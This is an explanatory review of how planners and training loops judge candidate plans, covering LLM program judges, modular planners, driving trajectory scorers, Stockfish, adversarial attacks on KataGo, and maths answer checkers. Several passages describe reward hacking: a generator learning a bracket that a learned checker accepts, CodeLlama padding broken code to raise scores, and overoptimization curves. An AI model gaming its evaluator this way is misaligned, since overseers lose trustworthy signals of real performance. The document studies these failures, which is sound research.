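The 90 per cent threshold applies to random errors, which the experimenters introduced into the evaluator, but real evaluators make systematic errors. An evaluator that overrates a certain kind of program will do so every time, and a longer search will find more programs of that kind. An evaluator that is 90 per cent accurate on a fixed test may therefore not be accurate enough in use.

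Tree search is also slow. With CodeLlama-13B as the evaluator on the harder database questions, re-ranking took 17 seconds per question, iterative correction took 76 and tree search took 296. In the tests with the spoiled evaluator, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as either other method.

The experimenters also tested real evaluators by showing them pairs of programs, one right and one wrong. CodeLlama-13B scored the right program higher in 58 per cent of pairs from the easier database set and 49 per cent from the harder one, about the same as guessing. GPT-4-Turbo did so in 76 per cent of pairs from both sets and 94 per cent in mathematics. Running each program and showing the evaluator the result raised CodeLlama-13B's figures to 84 and 80 per cent. But in the full planning test on the easier set, tree search with a specially trained evaluator that also saw these results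 got 67.5 per cent right, while re-ranking got 70.3 per cent.

The failures show how a better search method can make a planner worse. On the easier set, re-ranking got 37 questions right that iterative correction got wrong, and evaluator errors accounted for 29 of these failures. In 15 of those 29, the generator had already produced a correct query, but the evaluator scored a wrong one from a later round higher.

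The models in these tests date from 2023, and newer ones would very likely judge such programs better. GPT-4-Turbo already scored above 90 per cent on mathematics but was too expensive to include in the full planning tests. Each method's dependence on the evaluator's accuracy should carry over to newer models better than the scores do.

### Self-criticism and outside checks

CodeLlama-13B solved 39 per cent of the mathematics problems in a single attempt without planning, but 10 per cent when it judged and revised its own programs. When asked for a corrected program, it copied the old one and added explanations in ordinary English. The result would no longer run, but it shared words with the problem, and the evaluator gave it a higher score. This is the same problem as plan C's "easy walk", and here it appeared without any training against the evaluator.

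The experimenters then added a rule that gave zero to any program that failed to run, and the planner solved 42 per cent of the problems. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator, the same rule raised the result from 37 to 48 per cent. The rule does not assess the mathematics, and a program that runs can still be wrong, but the rule helped because it blocked the one error that the revisions had led to.

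Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati had reported a similar pattern with GPT-4 in tests in 2023 and 2024. The tasks included stacking blocks, colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points matched, and combining four numbers to make 24. Performance fell sharply when GPT-4 criticised its own answers and rose substantially when a reliable outside program checked them. Most of the gain remained when GPT-4 received no detailed criticism and simply had to try again. The checker therefore helped mainly by recognising a correct answer and stopping the loop.

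Later models are much more capable, but they still need outside checks. In Davidson and colleagues' tests of 2026 models, more reasoning before each verdict did not improve overall accuracy at checking facts. It made OpenAI's models more willing to accept both correct and incorrect statements. Smaller versions lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to confirm true ones. Losing the ability to reject is more harmful in a planner with a weak generator, because most of the candidates are bad.

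Using another company's model as the evaluator helps less than one might hope, because the two models can make the same mistakes. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered more than 90 per cent of questions about past stock prices correctly, but they were wrong on the same questions more than twice as often as would happen by chance. These questions tested recall of facts, which a planner could often look up instead. Self-criticism can still help on reasoning tasks. Tomihari and Ichikawa's Verify-Repair-Reselect helped in some of their tests but not in others.

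### A planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex

The Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) divides both generating and judging among several specialised parts. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) built each part from GPT-4, giving each one different instructions and at most a few worked examples. They compare most of the parts with regions of the prefrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain that people rely on for planning.

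One of their tests is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. They rewrote it as a puzzle about numbers in lists so that GPT-4 could not rely on having read about the original. The table describes the original version with disks for simplicity.

| Module | Its job in the Tower of Hanoi | Comparable brain region |
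|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | sets an intermediate goal, such as getting the largest disk to the last peg | anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | proposes two possible moves | none named |
| Monitor | rejects illegal moves and explains the fault | anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | works out the position after a move | orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | estimates how many moves remain from that position | orbitofrontal cortex |
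| Orchestrator | decides whether the planner has reached the goal | anterior prefrontal cortex |

The Actor revises its proposed moves until the Monitor finds them legal. The Predictor works out where each move leads, and the Actor proposes two moves from each new position. The Evaluator scores the positions at the end of this short search, and the planner adds the most promising first move to its plan. The planner repeats this process until the Orchestrator finds that the plan has reached the intermediate goal, then continues towards the final goal.

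Mondal and colleagues tested MAP in four domains. The first was finding routes between connected rooms, sometimes after a door had closed or the rewards had changed. The second was the Tower of Hanoi with three or four disks. The third was PlanBench, whose planning problems include deliveries by truck and aeroplane ("Logistics") and block stacking described with misleading names ("Mystery Blocksworld"). The fourth was StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged where there were several runs.

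| Task | GPT-4 with no examples | Best rival method | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the larger reward | 54 | 91 | 100 |
| Shortest path of four steps | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| Route after a door closes | 54 | 69 | 85 |
| Route after the rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 46 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Logistics | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |
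| StrategyQA | not reported | 84.7 | 87.7 |

MAP did best on every task except the one with changed rewards. Some tests were small, with 13 starting points for three of the route tasks and 24 problems for the three-disk puzzle. MAP also failed on about three-quarters of the PlanBench problems and made an average of 43 calls to GPT-4 on the three-disk puzzle.

The complete version of MAP solved 74 per cent of the three-disk puzzle problems. It solved 50 per cent without the TaskDecomposer, 32 per cent without the tree search and 27 per cent without the Monitor. Without the Monitor, 31 per cent of its moves were illegal, compared with none in the other versions.

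These results are good evidence for separate checking, but they do not show that resemblance to the brain helped. To test that, the planner would have to be compared with one that made the same checks but divided the work in a way unlike the prefrontal cortex, and no such rival was included. Mondal and colleagues give engineering reasons for two of the modules. They needed the Monitor because language models break the rules of a task, and the Orchestrator so that the planner could tell when to stop.

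On Mystery Blocksworld, MAP solved more than twice as many problems as the best competing method, even without tree search or the TaskDecomposer. Most of its advantage there probably came from checking each move. Extra model calls alone do not explain the gain. On the three-disk puzzle, a method in which several copies of GPT-4 debate their answers solved 25 per cent of problems, and an earlier form of tree search with language models solved 6 per cent, even with prompts taken from MAP.

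The Monitor's success is consistent with the failures of self-criticism, even though the Monitor and the Actor are the same model, because the Monitor's task is much easier. It compares one move with rules that its instructions state in full, while a model that criticises a whole solution has to work out what could be wrong. The Evaluator's task is also harder than the Monitor's, because no rule gives the number of moves remaining. In a run where MAP failed on six puzzles, the Monitor made no mistakes, and errors by the Actor and the Evaluator contributed to all six failures.

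A few lines of code could check whether a move is legal just as well, so the most useful evaluator in MAP is a language model applying a hand-built rule. MAP therefore offers less support for replacing such rules with learned judgment.

### Choosing among twenty plans with a learned critic

The Vision Language World Model, a planner, is a closer test of learned judgment because its evaluator was trained specifically for the role. In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025) trained the planner at Meta on about 180,000 videos of people doing practical tasks and on written reasoning. Given the start of a video and a goal, such as cooking tomatoes and eggs, it generates a list of actions, each followed by a description of the expected result, such as the pan now being hot. The planner produces 20 plans, and a separate learned evaluator,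 the critic, scores each one against the goal. Lower scores are better, so the planner returns the plan with the lowest score.

Most of the critic's training needed no human ratings. Chen and colleagues took part of a plan extracted from a video and either added the steps that came next, added steps from an unrelated task, or shuffled the order. The first change should lower the cost the critic assigns, and the other two should raise it. Training adjusted the critic until the better version in each pair had a lower cost by a set margin. They also used existing datasets of preferred and rejected answers to other kinds of questions.

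Five people then compared 550 pairs of plans from different sources, without knowing which source each plan came from. Chen and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The plans the critic rated highest scored 1261. Plans from Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger language model, came second with 1099. As a control, the planner also returned the plans the critic rated lowest, which scored 992. Under the Elo formula, the 269-point gap between the critic's highest-rated and lowest-rated plans corresponds to winning about 82 per cent of direct comparisons, so the critic's ratings were clearly related to people's preferences.

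The control does not show how much the critic improves on a single plan chosen without it, which would presumably score between the two. The paper's summary claims a 27 per cent improvement over planning without search, but that figure matches the ratio of 1261 to 992, and according to the text, the lower score belongs to the plans with the highest cost. Percentages of Elo scores also mean little, because the starting score of 1000 is arbitrary.

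Some of the control's plans were so bad that they were easy to beat. One recipe for fish curry included the step "Add significance". The critic also ranked some flawed plans best. Its top-ranked plan for a tapping gun ended the demonstration and then called for filling the gun with disposable scoops. That plan's cost was −7.58, well below the −4.86 of a sensible recipe for beef tacos, although the critic only had to rank plans for the same goal, not compare plans across goals.

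The human comparisons are limited because the judges read the plans but never carried them out. The plans that came with the videos scored 952, below the control, even though they won a larger share of their comparisons than the control did on all three sets of videos. Scores this close together are therefore not a reliable ranking. Many of these plans were also very terse. One for building shelves had entries such as "cut shelve" and "sand shelve", and people may have preferred the other plans partly because they were better written.

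Chen and colleagues also tested the critic without the generator. They took a complete plan, added irrelevant steps to the end, and checked whether the critic's cost was lowest at the point where the plan reached its goal. Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The critic was right 98 per cent of the time for instructional videos like those in its training data and 93 per cent for recordings from a first-person view. On plans from other sources, which listed actions without describing their results, it was right 73 per cent of the time for robot tasks and 48 per cent for WikiHow instructions.

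The missing descriptions explain part of the drop. When Chen and colleagues removed the descriptions from a set of first-person kitchen recordings, accuracy fell from 90 to 64 per cent. In use, the generator writes these descriptions itself, so a confident but mistaken prediction could lead the critic to score a poor plan too favourably. The critic's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the kind of plan it judges, even though nobody had trained the generator to get good scores from it. The search also covered only 20 plans, so it is unclear how accurate the critic would be with thousands.

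### Evaluation inside a single network

Engineers gave all of these planners an evaluator, but a network can also learn to evaluate plans without being given one. In 2025, Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues reported an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. Their network learned to choose moves by trial and error, and its design included no search procedure or explicit model of the game.

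Simple classifiers could nevertheless predict from the network's internal activity which way it would later push each box. These internal plans grew from the boxes and the targets at the same time, and the network appeared to abandon routes that would not work in favour of better ones. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different plan, the network's moves tended to follow that plan, which is evidence that the plans helped determine its behaviour. The network began to plan at about the same stage of training as it began to benefit from extra computation before moving.

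The Sokoban network learned from game rewards that people had written, so it still needed a scoring rule during training. But its success means that a planner may judge plans without a separate module that engineers can test or replace. They could remove MAP's Monitor and count the illegal moves, whereas with the Sokoban network they first had to find where it represented its plans.

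## Hand-built and learned scoring compared in driving, board games and mathematics

Researchers have used both hand-built and learned evaluators for the same job in driving, board games and mathematics, so the two can be compared. Most learned evaluators in self-driving research, like the Sokoban network, learn from scoring rules that people wrote.

### How a driving planner scores its options

Many driving planners use a form of best-of-n. The generator takes in camera images and the car's speed, and proposes a set of trajectories, each a list of positions and headings for the next four seconds. A scorer ranks them, the car starts to follow the highest-ranked one, and the process repeats a moment later. Some generators choose from a fixed list of thousands of trajectories compiled from recorded drives, while others produce a few dozen new ones for each scene.

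Researchers often compare these planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real traffic. It simulates the chosen trajectory for four seconds while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. It then applies a hand-built scoring rule, the Predictive Driver Model score or PDM score. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CLOVER*, give the formula as

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

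NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route on a scale from 0 to 1. TTC is 1 if the projected time to a collision never gets too short, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane, and the generator proposes four trajectories:

| Trajectory | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
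| Wait behind the van | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Squeeze past the van | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Pass with two wheels on the pavement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass slowly with plenty of room | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

Either of the two multiplied terms can reduce the whole score to zero, so no amount of progress can make up for driving on the pavement. Inside the brackets, a gain on one term can offset a loss on another. Waiting and squeezing past get the same score because progress and a safe time to collision both have a weight of 5, although most passengers would much rather wait. Choosing these weights is the same kind of decision as choosing the penalty for the hill in the errand example.

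The second version of the benchmark uses an extended score with nine terms. It adds vetoes for driving in the wrong direction and running a red light, and it takes lane keeping and a second kind of comfort into account:

extended score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16.

DDC covers driving direction, TLC covers traffic lights and LK covers lane keeping. HC measures comfort in light of the car's recent motion, and EC measures whether successive plans fit together smoothly. The extended score also cancels a penalty if the human driver in the recording would have received it too. This requires a recording of a person driving through the same scene.

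### Learning the measurements and keeping the formula

The PDM rule cannot run in a moving car because it requires the positions of other road users over the next four seconds. Ang and colleagues therefore trained a scorer to predict each of the rule's sub-scores from the camera images and the proposed trajectory. Their planner, CLOVER, puts these predictions into the official formula and picks the trajectory with the highest result. The scorer estimates facts such as whether a path will lead to a collision, while the hand-written formula still determines how much each fact counts.

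CLOVER proposes 64 trajectories per scene. On 12,146 test scenes, the trajectories it chose averaged 94.5 points out of 100, close to the 94.8 that the human drivers in the recordings earned. A perfect evaluator choosing from the same proposals would have averaged 99.4, so about nine-tenths of the shortfall from 100 came from the evaluator. Increasing the number of proposals from 32 to 64 raised the average only from 93.9 to 94.5, and with 96 proposals it was 94.4.

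The generator also learns from the scorer, so an inaccurate scorer can do more damage. Ang and colleagues alternate between two phases. In the first, they run the true rule on the generator's current proposals and fit the scorer to the results. In the second, the scorer picks good proposals from a frozen copy of the generator, and the generator learns to produce similar trajectories without moving far from the copy. When they updated both parts without alternating, the planner's score fell below 10. The scorer had to keep learning from the rule as the generator changed.

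They also prove a condition under which an imperfect scorer still improves the generator. Let p be the share of current proposals that are truly good, and q the share among the proposals the scorer picks. If training moves the generator a fraction α of the way towards those picks, with an error of at most η, the new share of good proposals is at least

p + α(q − p) − η.

The scorer can therefore make many mistakes, as long as its picks are better than the average proposal. In the test scenes, 35 per cent of all proposals had a perfect true score, compared with 70 per cent of those with a predicted score of 0.95 or more. With α at 0.1 and no error, the share of perfect proposals would rise to about 39 per cent. These percentages pool all the scenes, but the condition applies to each scene separately. High predicted scores probably come more often from easy scenes, where nearly every proposal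 is good, so the improvement in a difficult scene may be much smaller.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) relied on the rule even more heavily in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*. They trained their planner, ZTRS, only on the extended rule's scores, without having it imitate human drivers. In each training scene, they used the rule to score every trajectory in a fixed list of up to 16,384, so the planner could learn from all of them at once.

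Experiments with parts of the rule show how much the planner's behavior depends on what the rule includes. A planner rewarded only for safety scored 98.6 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, but 63 for progress and 25 for smoothness between successive plans. Adding progress to the reward raised the progress score to 84. Adding comfort raised the smoothness score to 77, while the collision-avoidance score fell to 97.8. Even with the full extended rule, the planner kept switching between plans, so the researchers had to add a penalty for switching, which reduced progress somewhat.

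On a set of unusual and dangerous scenes, ZTRS scored 45.5, compared with 41.7 for a similar planner that had also learned from human driving. On ordinary scenes, a version trained to imitate people scored slightly higher than ZTRS, 86.2 against 85.3. The extended rule graded both tests, which favours a planner trained on that rule. ZTRS also did better than its imitation-trained counterpart in a separate simulator where the car's actions affect what happens next. This result is better evidence that ZTRS had learned to drive, although the simulator's score shares several terms with the extended rule.

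An approximate scoring rule can run in the car if another model predicts the traffic. *CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that includes such a model. To choose a trajectory, the planner adds hand-written measures of safety, comfort and progress to the learned scores, so the rule acts as a second evaluator.

### Where the rule and people disagree

A rule that captures good driving should give skilled human drivers nearly full marks. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the extended rule this way on the benchmark's recordings. The human drivers scored close to 1 on all the safety terms, but only about 0.87 to 0.90 on lane keeping and progress. They sometimes moved out of their lane to give something more room, or slowed down where caution made sense.

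The lane-keeping term is 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. This lowers the total score by 2/16, as much as a 0.4 drop in progress does. For example, a human driver might move around a stopped car and get 0.95 for progress, while another trajectory stays in lane behind it and gets 0.6. If all the other terms are perfect, the human scores 0.86 and the other trajectory 0.88. The human would score higher only if the other trajectory's progress were below 0.55.

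Song and colleagues collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories, each including the human driver's. In each pair, either progress conflicted with lane keeping or the trajectories differed only in progress. They then fine-tuned a model that handles both images and text to judge such pairs. Its inputs were the camera views, a map with both trajectories and the rule's sub-scores for progress and lane keeping. On 1,166 test pairs, the trained judge matched the human annotator's preference 76 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the rule and 55 per cent for GPT-5 used as a judge without further training.

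The gap makes the rule look worse than it is, because the researchers chose pairs it was likely to get wrong. In the 503 pairs that differed only in progress, the rule always scores the faster trajectory higher. The annotator preferred the slower human trajectory in 304 of them, so the rule was bound to be wrong in 60 per cent of these pairs.

The judge's 76 per cent also calls for caution, because the annotator preferred the human driver's trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78 per cent. A judge that recognised the human's trajectory and always chose it would have done slightly better than the trained one. The training data could encourage this, because Song and colleagues assumed that the human's trajectory was better in the pairs that set lane keeping against progress. For the rest, they used labels from GPT-5. The test does not show how much of the judge's accuracy came from understanding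 traffic and how much from recognising human driving.

Swapping the order of the two trajectories changed the judge's choice in 18 per cent of the pairs. All the test labels came from the paper's main author, and nobody measured whether other drivers would agree with them. These results are fairly good evidence that the rule misses things people care about, but weaker evidence that a learned judge is ready to replace it.

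### Learning readable rules from human driving

A learned evaluator can be written as rules that people can read. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learned scoring rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating that something holds always or at some point during a period. It started with 83 conditions, such as "the car is within the speed limit" or "the car is overtaking", which people had designed and checked with some help from a language model. Training then determined how to combine the conditions and where to set their thresholds.

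Each building block gives a number between −1 and 1, and a positive number means that the statement is true. "Always" takes the lowest value over the four seconds, and "at some point" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. One of the rules the system learned was that a car that breaks the speed limit must overtake at some point. This is equivalent to "the car is within the limit or it overtakes", so its value is

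max(value for the speed limit, highest value for overtaking).

Anyone who can read the rule can see why a trajectory passes or fails. If a speeding trajectory gets −0.3 for the speed limit and its highest value for overtaking is 0.6, it scores 0.6 overall and passes. If its highest value for overtaking is −0.8, it scores −0.3 overall and fails.

The system learned only from acceptable driving, so it could settle on trivial rules that every human driver passes, such as "the car is speeding or it isn't". To counter this, Xiong and colleagues gradually tightened the thresholds and favoured "and" over "or". All the learned rules were trivial when either measure was switched off, but none were with well-chosen settings. The learned limits for comfortable acceleration were close to those from a user study. For forward acceleration, the learned limit was 1.1 and the study's was 1.23.

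The learned rules were compared with rules written by experts and with a neural network scorer from earlier work. Each scorer chose among the same 15 trajectories, and a simulator scored the resulting drive from 0 to 1.

| Scorer | Other vehicles replay the recording | Other vehicles react |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Neural scorer | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Learned rules | 0.92 | 0.93 |

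The learned rules beat the expert rules in five of nine scene types when the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion, and in six of nine when they reacted. The lead was larger with some other generators. For example, with one that samples accelerations, the learned rules scored 0.89 and the expert rules 0.83.

This is some of the better evidence that learning can improve on a hand-built rule without giving up readability. But Xiong and colleagues tested only one neural scorer, so the result doesn't show that neural scorers are generally worse. The learned rules also had access to the recorded movements of other vehicles over the next four seconds, and the final comparison still depended on a hand-built score for safety, compliance, progress and comfort.

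The speeding rule shows that the hidden premise also applies to readable rules. In scenes where overtaking was rare, such as following another car, training sometimes produced "keep to the speed limit" with no exception. That rule fits the recordings as well as one that allows speeding to overtake, but it will reject a sensible overtaking manoeuvre if the generator proposes one. A reader can at least notice the missing exception before the car is on the road.

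### Which examples a scorer needs

Most of a good generator's proposals are safe, so a scorer trained on them learns little about where safe driving ends. The PDM score changes sharply at that boundary, where a few centimetres can decide whether a trajectory scores 0.9 or 0.

In September 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, using two existing generators that they left unchanged. They shifted the human driver's trajectory in each scene in steps towards the edge of the road and, separately, forward towards the vehicle in front. For the forward shifts, they aimed for one near miss, with a gap of half a metre, and three collisions, with overlaps of up to a metre. The benchmark's simulator supplied the true sub-scores, and they trained the scorer on these examples as well as on the generator's own proposals.

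| Training examples for the scorer | DiffusionDrive | MeanFuser |
|---|---|---|
| No new scorer | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Generator's proposals only | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| Proposals and extra random examples | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| Proposals and designed near misses and violations | 90.1 | 90.4 |

The table shows extended scores out of 100, with a column for each generator. Adding the same number of random examples made almost no difference, so the benefit came from where the examples lay rather than their number. With MeanFuser, the share of scenes in which the planner picked a trajectory that failed a veto fell from 3.70 to 3.35 per cent, a drop of about 40 scenes out of 12,146.

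The improvement was small, closing only 6 or 7 per cent of the gap to a perfect choice among the same proposals. Lane keeping and progress got slightly worse with both generators. But the comparison with random examples is clear, and it suggests that people who train evaluators should look for the cases hardest to tell apart. The researchers could generate many such cases because the rule labelled them automatically. For the errand planner, a person would have to judge whether each borderline walk was too tiring.

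### Stockfish and the result of the game

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have developed since 2008. For most of its history, it judged positions with a hand-written formula that added up the value of the pieces and adjusted the total for factors such as pawn structure, king safety and how freely the pieces could move. The developers tuned the weights by testing, but they had to think of the factors themselves.

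In September 2020, Stockfish 12 introduced a small neural network as its main evaluator. Yu Nasu had proposed the design in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese board game. The network's input describes where the pieces stand relative to the kings. A single move changes very little of this input, so the program can update the evaluation without recomputing everything. This saving matters because Stockfish examines millions of positions per second on an ordinary computer. The network was still slower than the hand-built formula, so its evaluations had to be accurate enough to make up for a shallower search.

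The first networks learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations after it had searched ahead from a position. Those searches used the old formula, so the networks learned from a hand-built rule, as in CLOVER. But searching added information from several moves ahead, so the networks could learn more than the formula contained. Later networks also learned from games by Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero. The developers kept the written formula for some lopsided positions until 2024, when they removed it in Stockfish 16.1.

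The developers could test the network by having the new version of Stockfish play the old one and counting the results, without having to decide whether the network's evaluation of any position was correct. They test nearly every proposed change this way, on volunteers' computers, and accept it only when a statistical test on thousands of games supports it. The network initially improved Stockfish by roughly 80 to 100 Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64 per cent, with a draw counting as half a win.

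This is the clearest case of a learned evaluator replacing a hand-built one, but the network replaced only the estimate of a position. The rules of chess still determine who has won, so the network's mistakes eventually show up in the results. CLOVER cannot test the PDM formula in a comparable way, because it defines success as a higher PDM score.

### When an opponent looks for the mistakes

Games against ordinary opponents test an evaluator only on the positions those opponents reach. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave, Tom Tseng and colleagues reported training a program to find and exploit mistakes by KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than the best human players. KataGo was kept fixed during this training, and the attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

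The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. It won by exploiting KataGo's mistakes rather than by being good at Go. In its most effective attack, it got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. The same approach worked against other strong Go programs that the attacker had not trained against. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a member of the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

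KataGo's evaluator was therefore excellent on positions from its own games and badly wrong on positions that a strong player would have no reason to create. This is the same failure as with plan C and its "easy walk", but it happened even though every game ends with a known result. Those results correct an evaluator only on the positions it reaches during training.

Later defences helped against known attacks. In 2024, Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The new attackers won 91 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on positions people constructed to resemble the attack. They won 81 per cent against a version that the researchers had trained in repeated rounds, with attacker and defender training against each other, and 78 per cent against a Go program that the researchers built with a different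 kind of network.

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The defenders seem to have learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general principle. This suggests some caution about the designed near misses in driving, which cover two kinds of mistake that people thought of in advance. Other drivers rarely search for ways to make a car crash, so this may be less of a problem in practice.

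A hand-built Go evaluator would not have solved the problem. People spent decades trying to write one, and their programs were far weaker than professional players. A rule describing the ring attack would be easy to write once somebody knew about the attack, but it would help only with that attack.

### Checking answers in mathematics

Many mathematical problems have a known final answer that solutions can be checked against, but the same answer can be written in many forms. If the reference answer is 1/2, a checker should also accept 0.5, "one half" and 3/6. A rule-based checker is a program that converts answers to a standard form and compares them. A learned checker is a language model that compares both answers and outputs whether they are equivalent.

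Yuzhen Huang, Weihao Zeng and colleagues compared rule-based and learned checkers for mathematical answers in 2025. When the rule-based checkers accepted an answer, they were almost always right, but on average they rejected about 14 per cent of correct answers because of their form. These rejections became a bigger problem as the generator got stronger. A training procedure that relies on such a checker gives no reward for some correct answers, and it may push the generator towards problems and formats that the rule can handle.

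The learned checkers recognised more of the correct answers and were more accurate overall on a fixed set of examples. But some also accepted obviously worthless answers, such as a single bracket or a passage of meaningless text. Further training as a checker could make a model more accurate on the fixed set but easier to fool. When the researchers trained a generator against one of these checkers, the generator found a worthless answer that the checker accepted. Its reward kept rising while a separate check showed that its mathematics was not improving.

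The acceptance formula shows why the second kind of error is more dangerous. If half the generator's answers are correct, a rule that accepts 86 per cent of correct answers and 0.1 per cent of wrong ones yields accepted answers that are 99.9 per cent correct. With a learned checker that accepts 97 per cent of correct answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones, the figure is still 98 per cent. But if the generator learns to write a bracket that always passes, every answer can earn full reward without being correct. Testing on the fixed set did not reveal this error because the set contained no brackets.

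Huang and colleagues also tried applying the rule first and passing only the rejected answers to a language model. This recovers correct answers in unfamiliar forms and reduces the number of calls to the model. With a model not specially trained as a checker, the combination did better than the rule alone. The weakness remains, however, because the model can still accept the bracket after the rule rejects it.

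DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used rules to score answers when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason. This experimental model preceded DeepSeek-R1, and a January 2025 report describes both. A program compared final answers in mathematics with the correct ones, and test cases checked computer programs. The developers did not use a neural reward model for this training because it might suffer from reward hacking at large scale, and because retraining it would take more computing power and complicate the process. They did use learned reward models in a later stage of training DeepSeek-R1, to judge qualities such as helpfulness in general conversation, where there was no correct answer for comparison.

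Rules that check final answers also don't assess the reasoning behind them. A solution can reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, and a proof has no final number to check. A formal proof checker can verify every step, but someone must first write the statement and the proof in its language. For proofs in ordinary prose, the usual option is a learned evaluator. DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, used one to train its generator.

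### Why the same method fares differently

These fields differ first in how far developers can check an evaluator against an independent standard. In chess, the developers could replace the whole formula and measure the effect on game results. In mathematics, a reference answer defines what is correct, and the checker only has to recognise it in another form. In driving, a simulator can determine whether a path led to a collision, but not how much lane keeping should count when a cyclist needs more room. This is why driving researchers have had more convincing results from learning the measurements than from learning the weights. DriveCritic tried to learn the weights too, but its test depended on one person's preferences.

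The harm done by a single error also matters. Stockfish can misjudge a position, lose a game and still be the stronger program over thousands of games, but a thousand safe journeys don't make up for a car's collision. An average score is therefore a poor measure of a driving evaluator, and there is a good case for keeping a few written vetoes even if a learned scorer does better on average. When a mathematics checker accepts one wrong answer, the immediate harm is tiny, but it grows if the generator is in training, because the generator will then produce more answers of the same kind.

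The remaining differences probably depend mostly on how much effort goes into finding the evaluator's mistakes. Stockfish's test opponents try to win, but they don't train specifically against its network. KataGo's attackers did, and they beat an evaluator that had looked superhuman. In mathematics, the generator itself found the evaluator's mistakes, though no one intended it to. Driving falls somewhere in between, because CLOVER's generator trained against its scorer, but the true rule was used to relabel its proposals during training. An errand planner has no such rule, but a bad plan usually leads to nothing worse than a tiring afternoon, so the planner could learn from how the outings actually went.

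## Training a generator against a learned evaluator

Training a generator usually tests an evaluator harder than picking the best of a few candidates does, because every score changes the generator. If the evaluator overrates one kind of plan, the generator produces more plans of that kind in the next batch. Those plans also get high scores, so the generator produces even more of them.

Suppose one errand plan in a thousand contains the words "easy walk", and the evaluator scores those plans too highly. Best-of-10 can make such plans at most ten times as common, or 1 per cent of the plans it returns. Now suppose instead that each round of training multiplies the odds of such a plan by 1.1. After 30 rounds, fewer than 2 per cent of plans contain the words, and a person reading a sample might not notice. After 50 rounds about 10 per cent do, and after 100 rounds 93 per cent do.

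Most of the recent experiments train the generator with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each task, the generator writes a group of answers and the evaluator scores them. Training then subtracts the group's average from each score, usually divides by the spread of the scores, and makes the above-average answers more likely. Only differences within the group count, so overrating every answer by the same amount has no effect. But if the evaluator gives a small bonus for a certain phrase and the answers are otherwise about equally good, dividing by the spread magnifies the bonus and can strongly push the generator toward using that phrase.

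### The first measured curves

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured overoptimization systematically. Collecting human judgments throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and used the gold model to measure how the quality of the answers changed.

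The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. The optimizer's curse would explain a score that runs ahead of quality, but not a fall in quality. The researchers measured how far the generator had moved by d, the square root of its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original, and fitted two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d).

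Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the evaluator's errors offset that improvement. Both values depend on the method and the reward model.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, quality peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. That is a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 candidates to reach. Quality falls back to its starting level when d is 5, a divergence of 25, but best-of-n would need about 200 billion candidates to get that far, and few planners will ever draw so many. A training run can reach that divergence without unusual effort, which is a second reason why training finds errors that selection does not.

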